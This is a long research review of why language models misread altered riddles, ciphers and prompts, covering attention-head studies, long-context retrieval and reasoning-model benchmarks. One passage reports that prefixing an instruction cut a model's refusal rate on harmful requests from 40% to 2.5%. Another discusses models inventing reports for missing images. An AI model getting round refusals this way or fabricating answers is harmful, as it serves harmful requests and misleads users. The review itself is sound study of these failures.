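Differences are hard to detect when scores are near 100%, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with the letter i, o1 was again better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. It decoded shifts of 12 and 13 equally well when the sentences were probable, but did worse with a shift of 12 when they weren't. It also wrote far more hidden reasoning for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, though it got nearly all of both right. McCoy and colleagues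 suggest that the effect may persist because a model that writes out its reasoning is still generating probable text at each step, and because it may also be biased toward lines of reasoning that end in a probable answer.

*Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) reports similar patterns. Accuracy at decoding ordinary English was 100% with a shift of 3, 80% with a shift of 6 and 68% with a shift of 9. GPT-4o also did worse on nonsense words than on English ones, even with the familiar shift of 3.

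*CipherBank* (2025) provides clearer evidence of guessing. Models often replaced a word with a synonym, which a mistake in shifting letters would hardly ever produce. They had apparently decoded part of the text and filled in the rest from its meaning. When the researchers added noise to the 40 most predictable texts, Claude 3.5's score fell from 59.17 to 25.08 and o1-mini's from 24.25 to 5.83. The noise might have made decoding harder, but the drop in scores, together with the synonyms, suggests that the models had relied heavily on the text being predictable.

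It's less clear how much of the improvement comes from reasoning training. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, especially on Atbash, a rarer cipher that reverses the alphabet. The paper presents this as a sign that reasoning models generalise better. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which isn't a reasoning model, did better than o4-mini.

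Better instructions also remove some of the difficulty with rare shifts. *Strategy-Induct* (2026), a method for generating step-by-step instructions, helped most on the less common shifts, possibly because the instructions explained how to wrap around from one end of the alphabet to the other. With a shift of 10, however, it helped Llama 3.1 405B but made GPT-4o worse. If explaining a procedure fixes an error, the model probably lacked that procedure.

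The newest model named in these cipher results is o4-mini, from 2025, so we can't tell from them how the leading models of 2026 would do. The riddle study, which included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, is better evidence about newer models.

### When is it reasonable to assume a slip?

A model can register a changed word, make a good prediction and still give the user the wrong answer. The example below uses invented numbers.

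Suppose that among 100,000 texts, 99,900 are meant to be a classic riddle and 100 are meant to be a particular variant of it. Suppose also that 1% of the people who mean to write the classic make exactly the slip that turns it into the variant. That gives 999 accidental variants and 100 deliberate ones. If all we have is the text of one of these variants, the odds are about 10 to 1 that the writer meant the classic.

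The result depends heavily on the slip rate. At 0.01%, there are about 10 accidental variants and still 100 deliberate ones, so the odds reverse to 10 to 1 in favor of a deliberate variant. The two are equally likely at a slip rate of about 0.1%.

Web pages often print a riddle's answer right after the riddle, and a blogger who mistypes the surgeon riddle will still give the classic answer. So at the 1% slip rate, the best prediction assigns a probability of about 91% to the classic answer and 9% to the variant's answer. As in the parcel example, the changed word shifts the odds a lot, from 999 to 1 down to about 10 to 1, but the classic answer is still the most likely.

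People who type riddles into a chatbot also differ from people who publish them, because many want to test the model. If one in ten of them intends the changed wording, the same 1% slip rate puts the odds at about 11 to 1 that the change is deliberate. A model that has learned accurately from the web can therefore still misjudge what its users mean.

An ideal predictor would still give the phrase "emphatically male" its full weight. A model that fails to use it predicts less accurately than it could, so the error comes from what the network learned, not from prediction as a goal.

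### Questions with the right grammar and the wrong meaning

Models can also learn to associate a type of answer with the grammar of a question. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar et al., 2025) illustrates this with "Where is Paris located?" Keeping "Paris" and replacing each of the other words with a random one of the same part of speech can produce "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" A model that still answers "France" may be responding to the grammar and the word "Paris".

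To test this, they took facts about places, people, organisations and creative works, and gave each kind of fact its own sentence pattern. For example, they linked each place to its country with the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with". They trained OLMo-2, a family of open models, to complete the sentences, then tested the models with reworded versions and with patterns borrowed from other kinds of fact. The table gives the results for the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters.

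| Wording | Example | Usual pattern, % correct | Borrowed pattern, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 94 | 40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 93 | 42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 93 | 56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 13 | 24 |
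| Paraphrase with different grammar | "a fundamental association exists between" | 84 | 50 |

"Correct" here means that the model produced the original fact, which a careful reader would not do with a nonsense prompt. Zewe's MIT News article, *Researchers discover a shortcoming that makes LLMs less reliable*, reports that models often gave the original answer even when the question was complete nonsense. The figures for random words don't really support this, since they range from 7% to 28% across three model sizes, with and without earlier instruction tuning. The antonyms provide stronger evidence, with models producing the original fact 90% to 93% of the time.

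But some of the antonym sentences don't reverse the meaning. Something that lacks a detachment from France is, if anything, attached to it. Others reverse it more clearly, such as one saying that a place "rarely connects to" its country.

The low scores with borrowed patterns are also hard to interpret. Shaib and colleagues kept the sentences vague so that the words wouldn't reveal which kind of fact was wanted, which left the pattern as the main clue. In one test, the model had to complete a sentence about Catalonia written in the pattern it had learned for saying what kind of thing something is. It answered "province", but the expected answer was "Spain". The model's answer fit its training, and nothing in the sentence indicated that a country was wanted. So the experiment shows that a model can learn to rely on grammar when grammar is informative, but not how often ordinary training has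 this effect.

Shaib and colleagues therefore also tested models on existing instruction data. When labeling the sentiment of social media posts from instructions reworded with synonyms, GPT-4o scored 69% with "in-domain" patterns and 36% with "cross-domain" ones. However, they had sorted the patterns by whether the model answered correctly with the original wording. A model that fails with one wording will probably fail with a close synonym too, whatever the reason, so the sorting itself produces part of the gap. They call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because they couldn't confirm that these models had trained on the data. They didn't test reasoning models.

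A few individual replies are more convincing evidence. When asked the unusual question "What is not the attitude of this bulletin?" about a cheerful post, GPT-4o-mini replied that the attitude was positive. All three of its published replies to questions of this type dropped the "not", though it is easy to see, and answered the more common question.

In another experiment, Shaib and colleagues added an instruction from a reasoning dataset before 1,000 harmful requests, and OLMo-2-7B's refusal rate fell from 40% to 2.5%. When they replaced the instruction's words with synonyms but kept its grammatical pattern, the rate fell only to 35.7%. The words therefore seem to have mattered much more than the grammar.

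### Does a memorised answer survive later training?

A common explanation for the altered-riddle errors is that the surgeon riddle appears many times in the pretraining data, nearly always with the same answer, so the model learns a direct link from anything that looks like the riddle to "his mother". Later training improves the model's reasoning but includes few altered riddles, so the link survives. A similar-looking prompt then triggers the memorised answer, even when the model could work out the right one.

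This is a hypothesis, but it fits the finding that models that recalled a riddle better did worse on its altered version. It also fits the fact that later training is much shorter than pretraining. However, McCoy and colleagues say they are only conjecturing that pretraining matters more, and they leave the effects of instruction tuning to future work. There are at least three other explanations, and each may account for different failures.

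A model may simply lack the skill. The results on the reworded trivial puzzles suggest that this explains some failures and not others.

Another possibility is that training for helpfulness rewards answering over asking the user a question. People who compare two replies may prefer a confident one to "I don't see an image", so preference alignment would teach the model to answer regardless. This could explain many of the mirages and the plans for impossible tasks. It explains the altered riddles poorly, because "a fly" and "a walk" are both answers, and rewarding answers wouldn't favour one over the other. Researchers could test this explanation by comparing a base model with the finished version of the same network. If the failure appears only after preference alignment, the base model isn't the source. OpenAI successfully trained GPT-5 to admit that a chart is missing, which shows that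 later training can change this behaviour a great deal but doesn't show which stage produced it.

The model might also be correcting what it takes for a mistake in the prompt. This is hard to distinguish from recalling a memorised answer, since both produce the answer to the common riddle. A useful test would make a mistake less plausible without changing the correct answer. For example, the prompt could say once that the surgeon is male, then say it three times, then add that the wording is deliberate. A model that is correcting mistakes should switch to the literal reading sooner than one that is recalling a memorised answer. Failures on the male-surgeon riddle and on a puzzle explicitly described as not the Tower of Hanoi both suggest memorisation, but people chose these examples because the models failed on them.

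The most direct test would be to plant an invented riddle in a small model's pretraining data, with one copy for some models and thousands for others. Researchers could then test an altered version before and after the later stages of training. If the hypothesis is right, more copies should mean more errors, and the errors should persist. The MIT study is similar in some ways, but the order is wrong. Shaib and colleagues taught the sentence patterns to models that had already been through instruction tuning, as well as to base models, and both learned them about equally well. This shows that instruction tuning doesn't prevent a model from learning a new shortcut, not that an old one survives it. (Researchers can also look for the competing answers inside the network, as described in "How do details of the prompt lose influence inside the model?")

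### Does "trained to predict" mean "merely predicts"?

A system trained to predict text can do more than repeat what is common, because prediction often requires close attention to the input. For example, the best continuation of "17 + 34 =" is 51, and a model that gave a more common number would predict badly. Ku and colleagues argue that accurate prediction requires implicit inferences about the events a text describes, as well as about which words go together. McCoy and colleagues, who collected many of the failures, call next-word prediction a major source of the models' power.

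Whether training teaches a model to use a detail depends partly on how often the detail changes the answer. During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is −log₂ p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose a detail decides between two answers, each correct in half of similar texts. A model that ignores the detail can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of 1 bit each time. If the detail changes the answer in only one text in a thousand, a model that ignores it can give the usual answer a probability of 99.9%, for an average loss of about 0.011 bits. Learning to use the detail therefore reduces the average loss by nearly 90 times as much in the first case as in the second.

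So the same training can produce careful reading on some kinds of prompt and shortcuts on others. Most arithmetic problems differ from each other, so a model that ignores the numbers will constantly make prediction errors. Ignoring the surgeon's sex in the surgeon riddle adds very little error, because the riddle is nearly always the same.

Many models also pass tests that a model that only repeated common text should fail. o1 formed second-letter acronyms almost perfectly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of the altered riddles right. Their training went beyond predicting text, though, and rewarding correct answers can make a model more likely to give an uncommon answer when it is right.

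Researchers still disagree about what such training achieves. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggests that reasoning models do "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching. On this view, the text a model writes before its answer helps it retrieve something suitable from its training. Sébastien Bubeck, who works at OpenAI and so has an interest in the question, dismisses earlier results by Apple researchers that showed reasoning models failing on puzzles. He attributes the failures to a quirk in the training of models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed accept that failures in older or smaller models may not carry over to the newest ones.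 The Apple results concern different puzzles from the ciphers, so even if Bubeck is right, newer models could still do better on ciphers when the answer is probable.

People are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, and Ku and colleagues note that language models have the same bias. This bias doesn't settle whether models can follow an argument, since we don't take it as proof that people can't.

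## How do details of the prompt lose influence inside the model?

A detail in the prompt can affect the next word only if the network carries that detail to the place where it computes the word. Even then, something the network learned in training can outweigh the detail. Researchers have studied this mostly by giving small models a statement that contradicts a well-known fact, then altering parts of the network to see whether the answer changes.

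### Copying and recall

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of layers. A transformer keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds to those numbers. After the last layer, the network uses the final token's list to score every token that could come next.

Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. It consists of many attention heads, and each head scores how well every earlier token matches what the current token needs. The head then converts the scores into shares that add up to 1:

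share of token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(sₙ))

If three tokens score 4, 2 and 0, their shares are about 87%, 12% and 2%. The head mixes information from the three tokens in those proportions and adds the result to the current token's list.

The second part, the feed-forward block, works on one token at a time. According to the research that *ReDeEP* (2024) draws on, these blocks store much of the model's knowledge, while some attention heads copy words from the prompt.

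An answer can therefore come from the prompt, from memory, or from both. Suppose the prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks what the capital is. Copying from the prompt gives London and recalling from memory gives Warsaw, so the answer shows which had more influence.

### Turning heads up and down

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, tested 62,992 such prompts, pairing each country with other countries' capitals. They measured how much more each of the 384 attention heads in Pythia-1.4B added to the remembered city's score than to the false one's. One head in layer 15 consistently added more to the remembered city's score.

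Multiplying that head's output by −0.7 made the model give the false city 86.2% of the time, up from 26%, and the remembered one 4% of the time, down from 43%. A negative multiplier reverses the head's contribution instead of just removing it, so the result overstates how much the head normally matters. Strengthening the head raised remembered answers only from 43% to 50%.

The head mainly promoted geographical words, so it was not the general switch between memory and the prompt that this result suggests. The same adjustment failed on facts about other subjects, where the model more often gave answers that matched neither its memory nor the prompt.

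In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested models on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small, a model from 2019, repeated the prompt's false answer 96% of the time. They found two attention heads that favoured the true answer and multiplied those heads' attention to the false word by five. The share of true answers rose from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised the share from 30% to 50%.

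Giving "Google" more attention made the model less likely to say "Google". These heads lower the score of the word they attend to, so the model answers "Apple" even though the heads do little to raise that word's score. An attention map therefore doesn't show whether attending to a word makes the model more or less likely to say it.

It also raises the question of whether the change improved recall at all. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) presents the alternative that such heads suppress copying in general. If so, strengthening them would also make the model less likely to repeat a true statement.

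### Do the results hold up?

*On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments and found that GPT-2 couldn't supply the true answer to nearly half of the original prompts, but the main result held without those prompts. On Llama 3.1 8B, a newer model, similar changes to the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Either the effect is spread over more heads in Llama or the method for finding the influential heads doesn't work as well on it.

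The GPT-2 result also depended on the subject. Over half of the original prompts were about vehicles or computers and electronics, and many of the product names contained the answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". For most other subjects, the false answer still usually scored higher than the true one after the change.

Rewording the prompt was about as effective as altering the network. When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the unfinished sentence with a question, GPT-2's share of true answers rose from 5% to 50%, though on a somewhat different set of prompts. Much of the original effect seems to have come from the model finishing a sentence it had just seen.

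In *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) shifted the balance between memory and the prompt in larger models by removing selected attention heads. They tested eight models with up to 13 billion parameters. On questions about capitals that the models could already answer, removing heads that favoured the prompt raised the share of answers based on memory from 49.7% to 93.7% on average. Removing heads that favoured memory raised the share based on the prompt from 50.3% to 88.8%.

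They also gave GPT-2 XL a true statement and a false one about the same capital. The model chose the true answer 97.6% of the time, but when they blocked different routes through the network, the results suggested that it was copying the answer from the true statement rather than recalling it from memory.

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can push the model towards its memorised answer with one prompt and towards the prompt's answer with another. In Gemma-2b, switching off one head in layer 9 raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13 when the prompt contained a single false sentence, but lowered it by 0.17 when a coherent passage supported the same falsehood. Two of the four most influential heads reversed in this way.

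Combining changes didn't reliably help either. With a coherent false passage, Gemma gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. Switching off the best head raised this to 0.12, and switching off the best three raised it to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Later heads work on the output of earlier ones, so changing the earlier heads can change what the later ones do.

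### What "not" does

The wording of a question can matter more than which model answers it. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller repeated the capital-city experiment on 31 open models in *Memory vs. Context?* (2026). After a false statement about a capital, Qwen3-14B never preferred the remembered city with the original question format, but it did so 95% of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of" and the country's name.

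Larger models generally relied more on memory, but for some kinds of fact this was partly because the smaller ones hadn't memorized the facts. For example, the smaller Pythia models couldn't name the author of any book in the set, so they could produce one of the two answers only by copying from the prompt. Training after pretraining had no consistent effect. It shifted the Qwen3 models towards the prompt by about 13 points on average and the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models towards memory by about 21.

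In the test most relevant to faithful reading, Fouilhé and colleagues changed "is" to "is not". For example, the prompt might say that the capital of Poland is *not* London, which is true and gives no reason to answer London. The table shows how often seven Pythia models still ranked the city in the prompt above the real capital. In the last two columns, a paragraph about plant cells separates the statement from the question.

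| Pythia model | "is London", % choosing London | "is not London", % choosing London | "is London" plus paragraph, % | "is not London" plus paragraph, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 96 | 97 | 93 | 94 |
| 410M | 89 | 81 | 90 | 84 |
| 1B | 84 | 68 | 70 | 51 |
| 1.4B | 47 | 27 | 95 | 83 |
| 2.8B | 29 | 9 | 93 | 64 |
| 6.9B | 54 | 23 | 81 | 52 |
| 12B | 51 | 9 | 62 | 26 |

The smallest model copied the city named in the prompt, such as London, whether the prompt affirmed it or denied it. The largest model relied on the prompt less but responded strongly to "not". So a model that often repeats words from the prompt isn't necessarily reading it more accurately, and studies that count only how often a model "follows the context" can miss the difference.

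Adding the irrelevant paragraph made the 2.8B model choose the ruled-out city 64% of the time, up from 9%, even though the paragraph mentioned no cities or countries. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested the paragraph with the plain "is" statement on newer model families, some gave the prompt's answer more often and others the memorized one.

A coherent passage supporting the false statement had a more consistent effect, making all 31 models more likely to give the prompt's answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when a supplied text contradicted their training, four of five models followed the text in 94% to 100% of cases. Models therefore often use an answer that a text states outright, even if they learned a different one in training.

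### When there is nothing to recall

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces some of the steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers approximated parts of the model with simpler components called features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, it answered Sacramento. The model used "Dallas" to find the right fact, so recall can depend on the prompt.

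They also found features for declining to answer. These were active by default, but features for a familiar name could suppress them. The model could say that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but it declined to name a sport for an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers artificially activated the features for a known answer, the model said that Batkin plays chess.

This suggests one way a mirage could arise. A question about a chest X-ray is familiar, and if that familiarity is enough to stop the model from declining, it might write a report even though the X-ray is missing. This is only a guess, because the experiment was about names. The researchers also say their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

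### Losing a detail in a long prompt

Long prompts create another problem, because a head's shares of attention must add up to 1. In an invented example, one useful token scores 4 and every other token scores 0. The useful token gets 54.6/(54.6 + N) of the attention, where N is the number of other tokens. That is 52% with 50 other tokens, 5% with 1,000 and less than 0.2% with 30,000. The useful token would need a score of about 10.3 to get half the attention among 30,000 others.

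Real heads can learn to give useful tokens very high scores. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) identified "retrieval heads", which pick out information from anywhere in a long prompt. Researchers find them by hiding a short answer in a long text and measuring how much of it each head copies into the output:

retrieval score = answer tokens that the head copies / all tokens in the answer

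Some methods for saving memory lose facts from long prompts, apparently because they interfere with retrieval heads. But *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) points out that the score used to identify these heads counts only literal copying, so it can miss heads that find a relevant passage by its meaning.

A detail's position in the prompt also affects how well models use it. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) gave this problem its usual name. Its experiments, as described in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024), moved the document containing an answer to different places among irrelevant documents. Accuracy was lowest when the answer was in the middle and higher when it was near the beginning or end. The 2023 study also had models look up a value in a long list, and none of them did equally well at every position.

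Models may learn during training to overlook details in the middle of a long prompt. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) suggests that ordinary long-text training doesn't teach a model that important information can appear anywhere in a text. The paper reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short segments placed throughout long texts greatly reduced the problem. But this training also gave the model a lot of practice at answering such questions, so the improvement doesn't prove the paper's explanation.

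### When the question shares no words with the answer

For years, the usual way to test models on long prompts was to hide a sentence in a long document and ask about it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) argues that the sentence is easier to find because it has nothing to do with the text around it. The question also often repeats some of the sentence's words.

The NoLiMa test, short for "no literal matching", removes the words that the question and the relevant text would otherwise share. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which the text says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. The model can't find the sentence by looking for "Dresden", so it has to know that the opera house is there.

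*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives scores for two small open models on NoLiMa and on QA-1, a question-answering test that doesn't avoid shared words. The columns show prompt length in thousands of tokens.

| Test and model | 4K, % correct | 8K, % correct | 16K, % correct | 32K, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoLiMa, Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
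| NoLiMa, Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |
| QA-1, Qwen2.5-7B | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| QA-1, Qwen3-4B | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |

Both models got most of the NoLiMa questions wrong even at 4,000 tokens, so some of the errors probably come from missing knowledge or a failure to make the connection. Those problems don't explain why the scores fell so much as the prompts grew. Between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B lost more than half of its NoLiMa score but only about a tenth of its QA-1 score.

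Adjusting how the model represents word positions to suit each question raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score from 36.7% to 56.5% at 4,000 tokens and from 17.2% to 29.1% at 32,000. The model evidently had some unused ability to answer these questions, but most of the drop in score on longer prompts remained.

The content of the extra text matters as well as its length. *UNREAL* (2026) kept the necessary passage in the prompt and added either random passages or ones that a search had retrieved as relevant to the question. The retrieved passages lowered NoLiMa scores more than the random ones did, and adding more passages widened the difference.

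It's less clear whether models mainly fail to find the relevant passage or fail to use it afterwards. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) attributes the problem to finding the passage. It uses a version of NoLiMa in which models must also cite the sentence that supports their answer, which helps distinguish the two failures. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that longer contexts hurt performance even when the model has found everything it needs. Both could be true, since a model can have trouble finding one passage and trouble using another.

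### When the answer takes over

Each new word also depends on the answer so far, which grows as the model writes and can reduce the prompt's influence. In a chat model, the prompt and the answer form one continuous text, which makes their effects hard to separate. Researchers have studied these effects in translation systems that process the original sentence and the translation separately.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) measured how much each translated word depended on the original sentence and how much on the translation so far. The method, layerwise relevance propagation, starts with the score of the chosen word and works backwards, dividing that score among the parts of the network that produced it until it reaches the input words. The total stays the same at every layer, so for each translated word:

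share from the original + share from the translation so far = 1

Suppose, in another invented example, that the original text contributes 0.8 of the score for the first word of a translation and 0.3 for the tenth. Most of the tenth word's score then comes from what the system has already written. If the translation went wrong early, the system may be continuing its own mistake.

The researchers calculated these shares after correct translations, the model's own translations, and random ones. They found that systems trained on more data relied more on the original sentence. This is some evidence that more training on text doesn't have to make a model rely less on its input. In translation, though, the original nearly always affects what comes next, unlike the decisive detail in a surgeon riddle. Reliance on the original also didn't develop steadily during training, which went through several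 distinct stages.

A low share from the original isn't always a problem, since a translator may need little help from the original to write "York" after "New". It is a problem when the original should change the next word but has too little influence to do so. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) therefore compares the shares in invented translations with those in sound ones.

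Something similar could explain why the car-wash reply that opened with "Short answer: Walk" also ended by recommending walking, despite its own reasoning. The opening would have made "walk" more likely at the end. We can't tell from the reply alone, because whatever made the model choose "walk" at the start could have done the same at the end.

### From capital cities to altered puzzles

Researchers have done little to test whether these findings apply to the surgeon riddle, where "his mother" would be the remembered answer and "male" the detail that loses influence. One important difference is that the alternative answer in the capital-city prompts is a single word the model can copy, while an altered puzzle usually requires the model to work something out. When the boat's limit changes to 300 kg, for example, the model has to work out how many crossings the group needs, and a head that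 copies "300" can't supply that answer.

That difference might explain why models often follow a passage that names the wrong capital but still give the old answer to an altered riddle. Training might also explain it, since the training data contains many examples of answering from a supplied text and few altered riddles.

The choice of models also limits these findings. GPT-2 and Pythia are tiny by current standards, and most of the experiments used raw text instead of chat. Fouilhé and colleagues included newer reasoning models but let them write only ten tokens, which left no room to reason. Even in small models, the heads that matter change with the topic and wording, so we shouldn't expect to find the same few heads in Claude or GPT-6.

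Researchers could test the connection with two riddles that differ by one word. They would run an open model on both, then copy its internal activity at the changed word from one run into the other, one layer at a time. If copying changed the answer only in the early layers, the information that mattered would have already moved from that word to other parts of the network by the later layers, and researchers could trace it from there. If copying never changed the answer, the detail would have had too little effect from the start. The car wash distance experiments couldn't distinguish these cases because they measured only the final scores, and the mirage probes couldn't because they only read the network's activity without changing it.

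## Do reasoning models read more faithfully?

Sometimes they do. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more chances to notice a decisive detail, but it can notice the detail and still solve the familiar version of the problem. On one set of altered puzzles, two models gave far more wrong answers with reasoning on than with it off.

Reasoning may help a model read more faithfully because its early words shape its later ones. This seemed to happen when Jo's prompt made Claude Sonnet 4.5 state the task before answering the car-wash question. Restating a detail from a long prompt also puts a copy of it close to the answer, and a model that drafts an answer first can compare the draft with the question. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) gives the example "What is 6 + 3 in base 7?" The familiar answer is 9, but base 7 has no digit 9, so the correct answer is 12 (one seven and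 two ones). A model that writes 9 and then checks the base can still fix it, but the paper found that models tend to check too little on such questions.

*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that reasoning models correct themselves in roughly 21% to 55% of their responses, compared with 3% to 15% for comparison models. But a correction can make an answer worse, so it's more informative to run the same model with reasoning on and off. Grok-4-1, for example, got the car-wash question right only with reasoning on. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that reasoning also helped models understand indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to "Did you leave fingerprints?" On one set of these, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, by 17.5 points, and made none of the 14 models tested significantly worse.

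### Better planning, worse details

Results on explicit instructions are more mixed. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, gave models 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly 100 words. A model's score was the share of prompts on which it followed every instruction. Turning thinking on lowered the scores of five Qwen3 models by 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. It raised the scores of three of four Tencent Hunyuan models by 1.5 to 3.3 points and didn't change the fourth's.

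The average changes were small, but between 10% and 24% of prompts, depending on the model, switched between pass and fail. Thinking helped with instructions that require planning, such as keeping count across the whole answer, but hurt with instructions about exact form, where one stray comma means failure. Senthil Kumar grouped the instructions this way after seeing the Qwen3 results, which alone would produce some difference between the groups, but the same difference then appeared in all four Hunyuan models. Part of the harm came from longer answers, which leave more room for mistakes. Among answers of similar length, the loss on exact-form instructions was about 2 points instead of 8.5.

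Other tasks show a similar split. In *How Foundational Skills Influence VLM-based Embodied Agents* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Opus perceived and planned better when made to think before each action, but did worse at precise movements. On tasks about individual characters in *SyntaxBench* (2026), thinking sometimes lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy and made almost no difference to Gemma4-31B's.

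### Reasoning past the sensible reading

Restating a question can also make a model more committed to a misreading. In the forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?*, someone asks Gemini 2.5 Pro whether any mammoths were still alive in December and requests a one-word answer. Most people would take this to mean last December. The model's summarised reasoning interprets the question as whether mammoths ever lived through a December, expresses certainty, and never considers last December. The model answers yes. The question is odd, and as one commenter notes, the one-word limit kept the model from asking what the user meant. But the extra reasoning steps only strengthened the model's commitment to its first interpretation.

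In the study by Kou and colleagues, the models often started with the sensible reading and then abandoned it. People who hear "Some boys play" usually conclude that not all of them do, although the sentence is strictly true if they all play. With thinking on, Qwen3-8B drew this conclusion 28 points less often, and Qwen3-32B 51 points less often. Thinking made 30 of 40 open reasoning models, and GPT-5, read "some" or "or" more literally, but it made DeepSeek-V4 read "some" less literally.

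The researchers also cut the reasoning short. After 128 tokens, Qwen3-8B drew the everyday conclusion 37 points more often than with no thinking, but after 1,024 tokens it did so 22 points less often. Taking "some" literally isn't always a mistake, but here the question was what the speaker believed.

### ReasoningTrap

The best-known evidence against reasoning is ReasoningTrap, the test that Jang and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST built in 2025. It has 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. Of the mathematics problems, 34 come from the AIME, an American competition for school students, and 50 from a standard set called MATH500. To make them, GPT-4o-mini wrote five variants of each of 220 problems, another model filtered them, and a person checked what was left. The puzzles are variations on only ten ideas. In one, a car arrives at a garage that has infinitely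 many spaces and is only partly full, and the attendant needs to find it a space. (In the famous version the garage, or hotel, is full.)

The main score, p-pass@1, leaves out attempts in which the model apparently missed the condition:

p-pass@1 = correct attempts that registered the condition / all attempts that registered the condition

If a model registers the condition in eight of ten attempts and gets four of those eight right, it scores 50%. GPT-4o-mini is used to identify the attempts that register the condition, by comparing the first 15 paragraphs of each with the correct solution.

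On the altered AIME problems, the reasoning model QwQ-32B registered the condition in 81.8% ± 4.3 of attempts, compared with 75.6% ± 5.0 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, its counterpart without reasoning. Of the attempts that counted, QwQ solved 49.2% ± 6.8 and Qwen2.5 solved 59.1% ± 7.8. The ranges overlap in both comparisons. The paper doesn't define the ± figures, but they're about as large as we'd expect standard errors to be with 34 problems. If so, the ten-point gap in solve rates has a standard error of about ten points, and chance could easily explain it, though a problem-by-problem comparison might be more precise. Counting all attempts, the two models were three points apart, and on the puzzles QwQ gave more correct answers than Qwen2.5, 38% to 30%.

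The two models differ in training as well as in whether they reason, which can distort the comparison. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) tested whether models respond with warmth and restraint. In comparisons between separately trained models, reasoning seemed to do great harm, but switching it on within the same model did no significant harm in any of 11 cases.

ReasoningTrap includes four models whose reasoning can be switched on and off, and these are more informative. The table gives their results on the puzzles.

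| Model | Thinking | Condition registered, % | Correct when registered, % | Correct overall, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | off | 84.2 | 74.3 | 67.7 |
| | on | 96.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | off | 86.2 | 74.2 | 64.5 |
| | on | 97.4 | 38.5 | 38.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | off | 89.3 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| | on | 79.7 | 65.9 | 52.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 94.1 | 70.1 | 65.9 |
| | on | 94.1 | 69.4 | 65.6 |

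The Qwen3 models' drop of nearly 30 points is too large to be due to chance, even with so few puzzle ideas. Claude lost about 20 points and Gemini lost none, so reasoning can greatly lower a model's score but doesn't have to.

The last column gives the fairest comparison. An attempt counts as registering the condition if its opening resembles any step of the correct solution. A short answer that contains such a step is usually correct, but in a long chain of reasoning the step can appear and then be rejected. The p-pass@1 score therefore favours models that answer briefly.

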